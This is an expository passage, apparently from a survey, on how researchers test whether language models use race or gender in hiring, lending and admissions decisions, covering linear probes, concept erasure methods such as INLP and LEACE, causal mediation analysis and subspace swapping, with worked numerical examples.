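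The probes had AUCs of at least 0.990 from the earliest stage, after 1,000 training steps. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. For the largest model, their AUC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training and passed 0.9 only at the last stage. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, steering had no more effect than adding a random direction of the same length. It made the answers worse in four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helped in only one.

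This is good evidence that a direction can be excellent for prediction but useless for control, but it doesn't show that the models didn't use the information. By the end of training, the largest model usually ranked the correct answer highly, so some part of its computation must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect, but the model may have used a different direction or several at once. The steering test was also less sensitive in larger models. For the two largest, the typical noise was greater than the biggest effect Xun found anywhere, so these null results could be underpowered too.

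The probes' early success also calls for caution, because a model has learned little after 1,000 steps, and the tasks were controlled contrasts in which the wording of the prompt may have made the answer easy to predict. Xun repeated the study on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

### Less race in the activations, more bias in the answers

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that suggests a model can be biased by race even when it doesn't represent race. The study compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 before and after alignment, the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. Some prompts asked explicitly whether the model agreed with a stereotype, for instance that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Others only asked it to pair the words.

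In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced the share of biased answers to the explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but on the pairing task it increased the share that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts in a smaller Llama 3 model and inserted them into a new prompt about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned model rated colour as more likely, while the unaligned model rated the two about equally. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model rated race as much more likely. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training suppresses stereotypes only when the model interprets the words as racial.

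To test this explanation, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. Both results fit the explanation, but the fine-tuning examples also taught the model to discuss racial disparities, which could have made its answers more careful in other ways.

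A model that takes "black" to mean a colour isn't obviously using race. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could reasonably interpret it as racial, whatever its cause. That may be the right standard for harm, but proxy use requires the model to compute something that tracks race. The result also depends on words with two meanings. With racially distinctive names, the aligned 70-billion-parameter model gave biased pairings only 38.5% of the time, so the finding may not carry over to applications where a name such as Lakisha Washington signals race.

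In hiring comparisons, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that being Black counted slightly in a candidate's favour, and that the coefficient for being Black was about five times as large in aligned models as in unaligned ones. The coefficients for work experience and grades were also several times larger in aligned models. The unaligned models chose almost at random, so part of the increase reflects aligned models responding more strongly to the whole application.

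### What a probe result establishes

A convincing finding that nothing in a model's final activation predicts race would show that its approval rates don't differ by race. The model's decision to approve or refuse depends on that activation, so if the model approved one racial group more often than another, a probe could predict race better than chance by reading the decision from the activation.

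Establishing this with a probe would be difficult, though. If approval rates differed by five percentage points, predicting the protected attribute from the decision would give an AUC of only 0.525, far below the 0.64 that a test on 100 applications can reliably detect. An auditor could find the gap more easily by comparing approval rates. A null result at the final activation also wouldn't rule out a computation like the masked loan program, which sorts applicants by race in an earlier step and then hides the effect. Casper and colleagues suggest that a failed classifier would be fairly strong evidence against tailoring, but this therefore applies only to tests with enough power and to the activations that the auditor examined.

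A probe gives convincing evidence that race is encoded in the activations if it works on new names, does much better than it does with random labels, and does better than a classifier that sees only the text. For Washington's application, this would support the claim that the model had inferred her race, though a high score for her would still be the researchers' prediction from the activations and could be wrong. It would not show that the inference had counted against her. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes, as in amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe relies on.

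## Whether removing an attribute shows that the model relied on it

If a lending model relies on race, erasing race from its activations should change its decisions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses this reasoning to test whether a model relies on an attribute. The researcher alters the activations until a probe can no longer read the attribute from them, runs the rest of the model on the altered activations, and treats a loss of performance as a sign that the model was using the attribute. If performance doesn't drop, the attribute probably didn't matter much.

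Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT, an early language model, using grammatical properties instead of race. BERT predicted words that were visible in its input with 94.1% accuracy. Erasing the words' parts of speech from the last layer cut this to 61.9%. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. But erasing that information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Across the six properties they studied, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much BERT's accuracy fell when that property was erased.

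Any large change to an activation can harm a model, so the test needs controls. Elazar and colleagues removed as many random directions as the real erasure had. For parts of speech this meant 264 directions, and accuracy fell only to 89.7%. They also gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained its final step, to check that the missing property explained the loss. Performance recovered fully for parts of speech but not for the grammatical relations between words, where the erasure had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12.3%, not far above the 7.1% that the real erasure left, so the loss is weak evidence that BERT relied on those relations.

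### From many projections to one

Elazar and colleagues had to remove so many directions because they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an erasure method introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). The researcher trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, then removes the probe's direction from the activations, so that every input has the same value along it. Other directions usually still carry some of the information, so the researcher trains another probe on what remains and repeats until probes do no better than guessing. Each round also removes any other information that lay along the same direction.

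Later methods remove less. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, which trains an eraser that picks a few directions to remove against a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the rest. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler method that removes one direction, the difference between two groups' average vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

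Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one direction can be enough. They proved that linear classifiers can't detect an attribute from activations if and only if every group has the same average activation, or equivalently, no coordinate of the activations covaries with the attribute. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average activation, so equal average activations give equal average scores. A classifier trained in the usual way, by minimising a convex measure of error, then can't do better than giving everyone the same answer.

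LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages coincide while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is an activation and $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P$ then keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from $x$ removes the linear information about the attribute.

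With two groups there is only one direction to remove, and the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}\;c$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $c$ lists each coordinate's covariance with the attribute. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to calculate these quantities. On new applications, the averages may differ slightly.

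The choice of eraser can change the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. They also erased parts of speech from one layer at a time. BERT's performance fell most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two erasers would lead to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech.

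### A worked example

Suppose a lending model's activations have two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, tracks race and the second, $x_2$, tracks credit. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The model approves anyone whose $x_2$ is above 0.5 and does not use $x_1$. One applicant has the activation (2, 1), so the model approves her.

If only $x_1$ covaries with race, $c$ is (1, 0). Its length doesn't matter, because it cancels out of the formula. The inverse of the covariance matrix is

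$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so the top of the fraction is $(2-0.5)/0.75=2$ and the bottom is $1/0.75\approx1.33$. LEACE subtracts 1.5 times (1, 0), which turns (2, 1) into (0.5, 1). The first coordinate doesn't become 0, because LEACE keeps the part of it that credit predicts, and credit has no covariance with race here. The model still approves the applicant, and a researcher would rightly conclude that it didn't rely on race.

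Now suppose credit also covaries with race, 0.4 times as strongly as $x_1$ does, so that $c$ is (1, 0.4). The fraction becomes $2/1.013\approx1.97$, and

$$r(2,1)\approx(2,1)-1.97\,(1,\,0.4)\approx(0.03,\,0.21)$$

The erasure removes most of this applicant's credit signal, and the model now refuses her. For an applicant at (−2, 1), with the same credit but the opposite race signal, the erasure raises the credit coordinate from 1 to 1.89. Someone who followed the reasoning of amnesic probing would conclude that the model relied on race, even though it never used $x_1$.

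The changed decision shows only that the model relied on something that covaries with race, as many lawful lending criteria do. If we wrongly concluded that the model relied on race itself, removing random directions as a control wouldn't expose the mistake. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a random direction will hardly ever align with credit, so removing it would leave the decisions unchanged and make the false result look more convincing.

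### When the attribute overlaps with the task

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no eraser avoids this conflict. Suppose 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants have high incomes, and the activations contain a neutral income score that is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. The score averages 0.8 for white applicants and 0.6 for Black applicants, so it gives a linear classifier some information about race. To hide race from that classifier, an eraser must make the two averages equal.

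Erasing race from the population as a whole either damages the score's information about income or leaves race readable among people with similar incomes. For example, erasure can shift the income score by adding 0.2 for every Black applicant. High-income applicants then score 1.2 if they are Black and 1 if they are white, so anyone who knows an applicant's income can read her race from the score. In general, if the groups' shares of high earners differ by $\beta$ and the erased score differs by $d$ between high and low incomes in both groups, then it must differ by $\beta d$ between Black and white applicants with the same income.

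He and colleagues tested this on images. In one case, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in a chest X-ray, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which many patients with collapsed lungs have. After LEACE, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier that saw only the erased data was worse at identifying patients with tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

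Belrose and colleagues' results on text fit the same pattern. They erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. They then measured how much the classifier's accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased activations. Their erasure method, LEACE, had made men's and women's activations equal on average overall, but not necessarily within each profession.

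He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes only the differences between people with the same task label. In the lending example, it would remove signals of race among applicants with the same income and could leave the neutral income score alone. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it requires data on both race and the task label. Someone must also decide which differences between groups belong to the task, and people will disagree about this if they disagree about whether postcodes are a legitimate lending criterion.

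Probe-based erasers such as INLP can also remove information about the task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use features of the task even when the attribute's features alone would give it perfect accuracy. For instance, a probe for gender may also use profession if that separates the hardest cases by a wider margin. INLP then erases some of the information about profession along with gender.

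Kumar and colleagues checked this on classifiers they had trained on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so the classifiers could not have learned to rely on it. In one dataset, the task was to judge the sentiment of tweets and the attribute was the author's race. Erasing race should have had no effect. But when race was correlated with sentiment in the data they gave to INLP, repeated rounds reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 60%, where guessing gives about 50%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier used race.

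Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On a synthetic task, stopping when accuracy first dropped left the classifier more dependent on the attribute than before the erasure, because INLP had mixed the attribute into the features the classifier used. LEACE came out a year later and needs no probe, so these experiments aren't direct evidence against it, but the worked example shows that it can also make a model appear to have relied on an attribute when it didn't.

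### What erasure can miss

Erasure can also fail to remove information that the model uses. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every white applicant, while half of Black applicants have 1 and the other half have −1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE does not change the coordinate, and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from it. But squaring the coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, and a language model's layers can compute such functions.

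Gonen and Goldberg (2019) gave an early warning in *Lipstick on a Pig* that information about an attribute can survive attempts to remove it. They examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for individual words. Both methods targeted the direction from "she" to "he". After this, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They then trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words that had originally leaned towards one gender, and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning 88.9% of the time after one method and 96.5% after the other, compared with over 98% for the unaltered vectors. Neither method has LEACE's guarantee against linear recovery, so a linear classifier might have recovered some of this too.

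Erasing nonlinear information is much harder. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can do it in general without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this "largely an open problem". The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) guarantees complete erasure only if the activations take a finite number of values whose distribution the researcher can estimate.

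In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti argue that earlier nonlinear methods, such as the one in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), prevent only particular kinds of classifier from recovering the attribute. Their own method trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between the activations and the attribute, while trying to preserve the information needed for the task. This may suit a company that wants to hide gender before training a new classifier. But an auditor has to put the erased activations back into the original model, whose later layers were not trained on such heavily altered input.

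Later layers can also recover an attribute that has been erased. If an auditor erases race at layer 10 but the activations still identify the applicant as Lakisha, layer 11 may infer her race again from her name. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than usual. So if erasing race at a single layer doesn't change the decision, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't use race.

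Belrose and colleagues propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each new eraser to the output of the already scrubbed layers before it. On Meta's LLaMA 7B, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its overall frequency alone. They concluded that the older method damages unrelated information and would have exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech. Some of the increase under LEACE may also come from such damage, since parts of speech overlap with much of the other information a model needs to predict text.

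### An easy test for erasure

The biographies that Belrose and colleagues used come from Bias in Bios, a dataset labelled with gender and profession that is often used to test erasure. In a common exercise, researchers train a classifier to tell nurses from professors on biographies in which all the nurses are women and all the professors are men, then try to remove its dependence on gender. On a small language model, such a classifier correctly labelled only 63% of a balanced set of biographies. Removing gender-related features from the model and retraining the classifier raised its accuracy to 93%.

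Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training works nearly as well. The classifier is then 86.5% accurate when it reads the same layer of the model and 93.7% accurate when it reads an earlier one. A handful of words evidently carry most of the gender signal that misleads the classifier, so an eraser can succeed on this test by doing little more than deleting them. That doesn't show that it could remove race from a letter in African American English, where the signal isn't confined to a few words. Unlike deleting words, methods that work on internal features can reveal a dependence nobody had thought to look for.

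### Erasing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried erasure on a more realistic task in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using real résumés and changing only the names and pronouns. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four with public weights: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

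Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. They ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on fair hiring, and one ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. The instructions seemed to work in a simple prompt, where racial gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

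With these details, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt described Meta. When the models were biased, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's page included phrases about diversity, but removing them from the prompts for the three commercial models left the gaps about as large. Palantir's description also produced gaps in the same direction.

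Karvonen and Marks don't identify what inside the models made the instructions fail. They point out that an instruction only tells the model not to use demographic information, which remains available, and that the instruction's effect depended unpredictably on the rest of the prompt. For example, when the prompt described Meta, the three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons first. They came back when the prompt also called for only the top 10%, and an employer can't test every such combination.

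They therefore changed the activations of the four open models with a technique called affine concept editing. Like Tripathy and Buckmann, they started from the average difference between activations for prompts about Black and white people. They divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gives $u$. The edit is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

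where $v$ is an activation and $b$ is halfway between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If those positions are 1 and 3, the edit moves every activation to 2. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits at every token and every layer. They chose the midpoint because moving everything to 0 had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Affine editing lacks LEACE's guarantee. Dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction, and removing the new direction usually leaves some difference between the groups' averages. Karvonen and Marks also took the directions from short, artificial scenarios unrelated to the résumés. This made the task harder, because race subspaces found with one prompt template can fail on another. Still, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5.

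The size of these gaps is better evidence of reliance than a general loss of performance, which amnesic probing measured. An edit that merely damages a model's judgement of résumés should affect both versions of a résumé about equally, but this edit mainly removed the difference between them. That supports the claim that the names and pronouns had influenced decisions through the edited directions, though a comparison with random directions would strengthen it. The result doesn't show that the race direction represents race alone, because names also suggest class and age.

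Karvonen and Marks partly addressed that doubt by replacing the names on the résumés with membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced that gap as well, although its directions came from a separate dataset that didn't rely on colleges. Names and colleges differ in many ways, so race is a plausible explanation for why the same edit worked for both. But colleges also signal prestige and region, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't isolate race completely.

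The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. Average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points in the simple prompts, but in the realistic ones the smaller Gemma-3's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't easily explain a 13.5-point rise. If half the candidates are Black, closing a 12-point racial gap by treating everyone like the favoured group raises the average by only 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap adds another 6. The edit probably affected something besides race and gender.

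The models' stated reasons showed no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also found no mention of either in Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning about 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent demographics. In one case, it accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. It noted a military background and an unpolished format both times, but judged Williams worth interviewing "despite some format issues" and counted the format against Baker. Both decisions would have seemed plausible to an employer who read only the explanations.

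### Removing the stereotype and keeping the attribute

Erasing race throughout a model is a blunt test of whether race affects one kind of decision. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove stereotypes about professions from Gemma-2-9B while preserving its ability to recognise the race or gender that a name suggests. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature has a meaning that a person can recognise.

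They selected features either by attribution, which picks those that most affect the probability of the model's answer, or by correlation, which picks those that tend to be active when a particular group is present. They then switched off the top 100 features at each layer. To measure bias, they had the model assign a race or gender to professions such as engineer and cashier, and calculated how far its answers were from an even split between groups.

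Switching off the attribution features for race and names reduced racial stereotyping by 34.2% and lowered accuracy at recognising race from names by only about 2%. For gender, the same approach reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved recognition. A model that answered at random would also show no bias on this measure, but general damage is a less likely explanation because the model could still recognise race from names almost as accurately as before. The results suggest that recognising a group and stereotyping it depend on partly separate features.

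Shan and Mueller found that the most important attribution features responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, with no explicit reference to any group. They suggest that the model had learned to associate such language with particular groups and was using it as a proxy for competence. An auditor who searched only for features that obviously represent race would have missed these features.

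Racial stereotyping fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. When Shan and Mueller tested the model's predictions of the education each profession required, switching off attribution features increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Switching off correlation features reduced the same bias by 30.7%. A reduction in bias after switching off a set of features is therefore some evidence that the model was using them, but an increase may mean only that the model has defaulted to its most common answer.

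## Whether swapping internal states can separate use of race from other inferences

A lending model can infer both an applicant's race and her wealth from her postcode. If it scores her lower because of her postcode, it may be using either inference or both. Only the inference about race would make this proxy use of race. Erasing race from the model's internal states separates the two poorly, because it also removes signals correlated with race.

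Another test is activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one application into its run on another. The researcher can copy just part of the activation. If that part holds the inference about race and nothing else, any change in the decision is due to that inference.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to divide an effect between the routes that produce it. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches for which patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to gender bias in language models, treating the model's internal components as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in the example.

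For lending, suppose two applications differ only in postcode, and call the part of the activation that holds the inference about race the race state. The analysis then measures three quantities:

- **Total effect:** the change in the model's score when the researcher changes the postcode and lets everything else follow.
- **Indirect effect:** the change when the postcode stays the same but the race state takes the value it would have had under the new postcode.
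- **Direct effect:** the change when the postcode changes but the race state keeps its old value.

"Direct" covers every route that bypasses the race state, including the one through wealth, and has nothing to do with direct discrimination in law.

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. For this prompt, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They found a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it had for "man".

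They also studied attention heads, the components that move information between words, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. A later study of debiased models, *What Changed?* (2022), found that the layers containing the most important heads differed between models.

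The nurse example has the same weakness as the postcode example. "Man" differs from "nurse" in gender, but it also doesn't name a profession, so copying a neuron's value for "man" into the other run may carry over both differences.

### A postcode with two routes

Suppose a model's activation has a race state $r$ and a wealth state $w$, and a change of postcode raises $r$ by 1 and lowers $w$ by 2. The model's score falls by 0.3 for each unit of $r$ and rises by 0.5 for each unit of $w$. The total effect is

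$$-0.3\times 1+0.5\times(-2)=-1.3$$

Swapping only the race state lowers the score by 0.3, which is the indirect effect through race. Changing the postcode while holding the race state fixed lowers the score by 1.0.

The race route accounts for less than a quarter of the drop, but it can still determine whether an applicant gets a loan. If the model approves scores above zero, an applicant who scores 1.1 with the old postcode is approved, but with the new one she scores −0.2 and is refused. Without the race route, she would score 0.1 with the new postcode and get the loan. An applicant who scored 0.8 with the old postcode would be refused with the new one, with or without the race route.

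The two effects add up to the total because the score is a simple sum. This would change if the model subtracted 0.3 for race only when the applicant also looked poor. Swapping the race state into the original, wealthier-looking application would then have no effect, and changing the postcode while holding the race state fixed would still give −1.0. The total would be −1.3, so neither measurement would include the 0.3 that depends on race and wealth together. An auditor could find it by putting the old race state into the application with the new postcode. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total in GPT-2, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear, but the same may not be true of a lending model.

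A harder problem is that nobody tells the analyst which direction is race. Suppose she estimates it from the average difference between Black and white applicants' activations. If the Black applicants in her sample are poorer, the direction will tilt towards poverty. When she swaps an activation along a direction $d$ of length 1, the score changes by

$$(g\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

where $g=(-0.3,\,0.5)$ contains the model's weights and $\Delta=(1,\,-2)$ is the change that the postcode causes. For the tilted direction $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, this is $-0.54\times 2=-1.08$.

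| Direction the analyst calls race | Effect along that direction | Effect of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| (0.8, −0.6), tilted towards poverty | −1.08 | −0.22 |
| (0.8, 0.6), tilted towards wealth | −0.02 | −1.28 |

The model and the two applications stay the same, and the effects always add up to −1.3. By turning the direction further, the analyst could attribute almost any share of the drop to race, from none to all.

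She therefore needs evidence about the direction from a source other than the decision. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, judge an intervention by its completeness (whether the targeted property changes as intended) and its selectivity (whether other properties stay the same). They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, so excellent completeness can't make up for poor selectivity. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, give 0.45.

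Their experiments are about grammar, where a researcher can easily make the subject of a sentence plural without changing the other nouns. An auditor could similarly try writing applications in which signals of race and wealth vary independently. A good race swap would change a probe's estimate of race but not of wealth. Even this would fail if the model had merged the two into a single representation of the neighbourhood that later layers use as a whole, because there would be no separate use of race to find.

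### Searching for a race subspace

Distributed alignment search looks for the right part of the activation by training. The researcher first states a hypothesis about how the output should change if one variable, such as inferred race, took its value from another input. The search then adjusts a subspace, a set of directions, until swapping it produces the predicted outputs. If $t$ is the application under test and $s$ is the one that supplies the new value, the swapped activation is

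$$h'=P^{\perp}h(t)+P\,h(s)$$

Here $P$ keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace and $P^{\perp}$ keeps everything outside it. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the swap gives the predicted output.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used this method on two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models made admissions decisions for 20 universities and hiring decisions for 40 kinds of job. Each made-up applicant's profile gave a name, which signalled race, and three qualifications, such as grades or years of experience.

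Both models were biased. In one sample, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names, while LLaMA hired 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with White names. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't help. Some instructions made Gemma more biased, and others made it reject nearly everyone.

To train the subspace, Nguyen and Tan paired applicants with different names and qualifications. They asked the model about the first applicant's qualifications under the second applicant's name, and used its answer as the predicted result of the swap. A subspace that copied the model's decision about the second applicant would often have failed, because the two applicants' qualifications differed. Gemma's best subspaces matched the prediction for 85% of new pairs in admissions and 84% in hiring, and LLaMA's best matched it for 72% to 74%.

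They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They measured bias by how much decisions for the four racial groups differed when qualifications were the same, on a scale from 0 to 50.

| Model and task | Bias before | Bias after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 |
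| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 |

Averaging reversed the bias in LLaMA's hiring decisions and made it worse. The model then hired 85% of applicants with White names and 20% of those with Asian names. Removing the subspace entirely was even riskier. It cut Gemma's bias in admissions to 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Removing a random subspace of the same size also made the model reject every applicant.

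Gemma's results are good evidence that the subspace carries much of the names' effect on decisions, but weaker evidence that it carries race. The search was trained to reproduce the decision the model would have made under another name, so nothing in that training excluded wealth, class or anything else that a name suggests. The subspaces were also large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072.

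The swap's location adds to the doubt, because it worked best at the last token of the prompt, more than halfway through Gemma's layers. Nguyen and Tan point out that this activation must reflect race if race affects the answer, because the model computes the answer from it. But by that stage the activation may hold only the name's contribution to a "yes" or "no", with race and wealth already combined. Swaps at the name itself reached at most 66%, perhaps partly because names of different lengths misalign the tokens.

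A general representation of race should work in other prompts. The subspace learned from Gemma's admissions prompts reduced bias in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, averaging over the subspace cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging over the subspace reduced bias from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire activation reduced it almost as much, to 5.1. LLaMA's subspaces didn't usefully reduce bias in any new setting. An auditor who learned a race subspace from one version of a bank's prompt would therefore have to test it again whenever the bank changed the wording.

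### Stated and inferred race

The failure with stated race may mean that models represent stated and inferred race differently. *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences from clinical notes. Some sentences stated the patient's race, and others only hinted at it, for instance by saying that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

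Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on sentences that state a person's race and sentences that only imply it, then looked at which words in the model's vocabulary each probe's direction most favoured. The directions for stated race favoured words such as "Asian" and "African", while those for inferred race favoured places such as Haiti, Russia and Vietnam. An auditor who learned a direction from sentences that state race could therefore miss much of what the model infers from a language or birthplace.

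Hu and colleagues next asked the models to guess patients' race from the hints alone. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then selected neurons in the last four layers whose outputs pointed along the probes' directions, and pushed their values strongly negative. In the cases the models had got wrong, changing the neurons for stated race eliminated the original wrong answers in all three models, while changing those for inferred race left some errors in place. The researchers suggest that several parts of the network process indirect cues, so other parts compensate when one is suppressed.

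A simpler explanation is that the task required the model to name a race. Neurons in the last few layers that promote the word "Asian" can control that answer without playing any role in how the model interprets a birthplace. A loan decision doesn't require the model to name a race, so the neurons for stated race might matter much less there. The intervention also forced neurons to extreme values instead of copying their values from another patient's note, so it shows that the neurons can change the answer but not how they affect it in ordinary operation.

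### The dispute over dormant pathways

Even a swap that uses values from real inputs can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x,\,0,\,x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. They call the first unit disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and the second dormant because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

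Swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden units from $(1,\,0,\,1)$ to $(3,\,2,\,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, exactly what an input of 5 would produce, though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed. If the first unit recorded race and the third recorded credit, the same swap would make the score depend on race in a model that normally computes the score without it.

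Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody, the right answer is Mary, the name that isn't repeated. The researchers used alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in one layer's hidden units. Swapping along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while swapping all of those units together slightly strengthened the preference, by 8%. When they discarded the part of the direction that couldn't affect later steps, its effect fell to 13.5%, so most of the original effect had depended on variation that doesn't normally affect the model's output.

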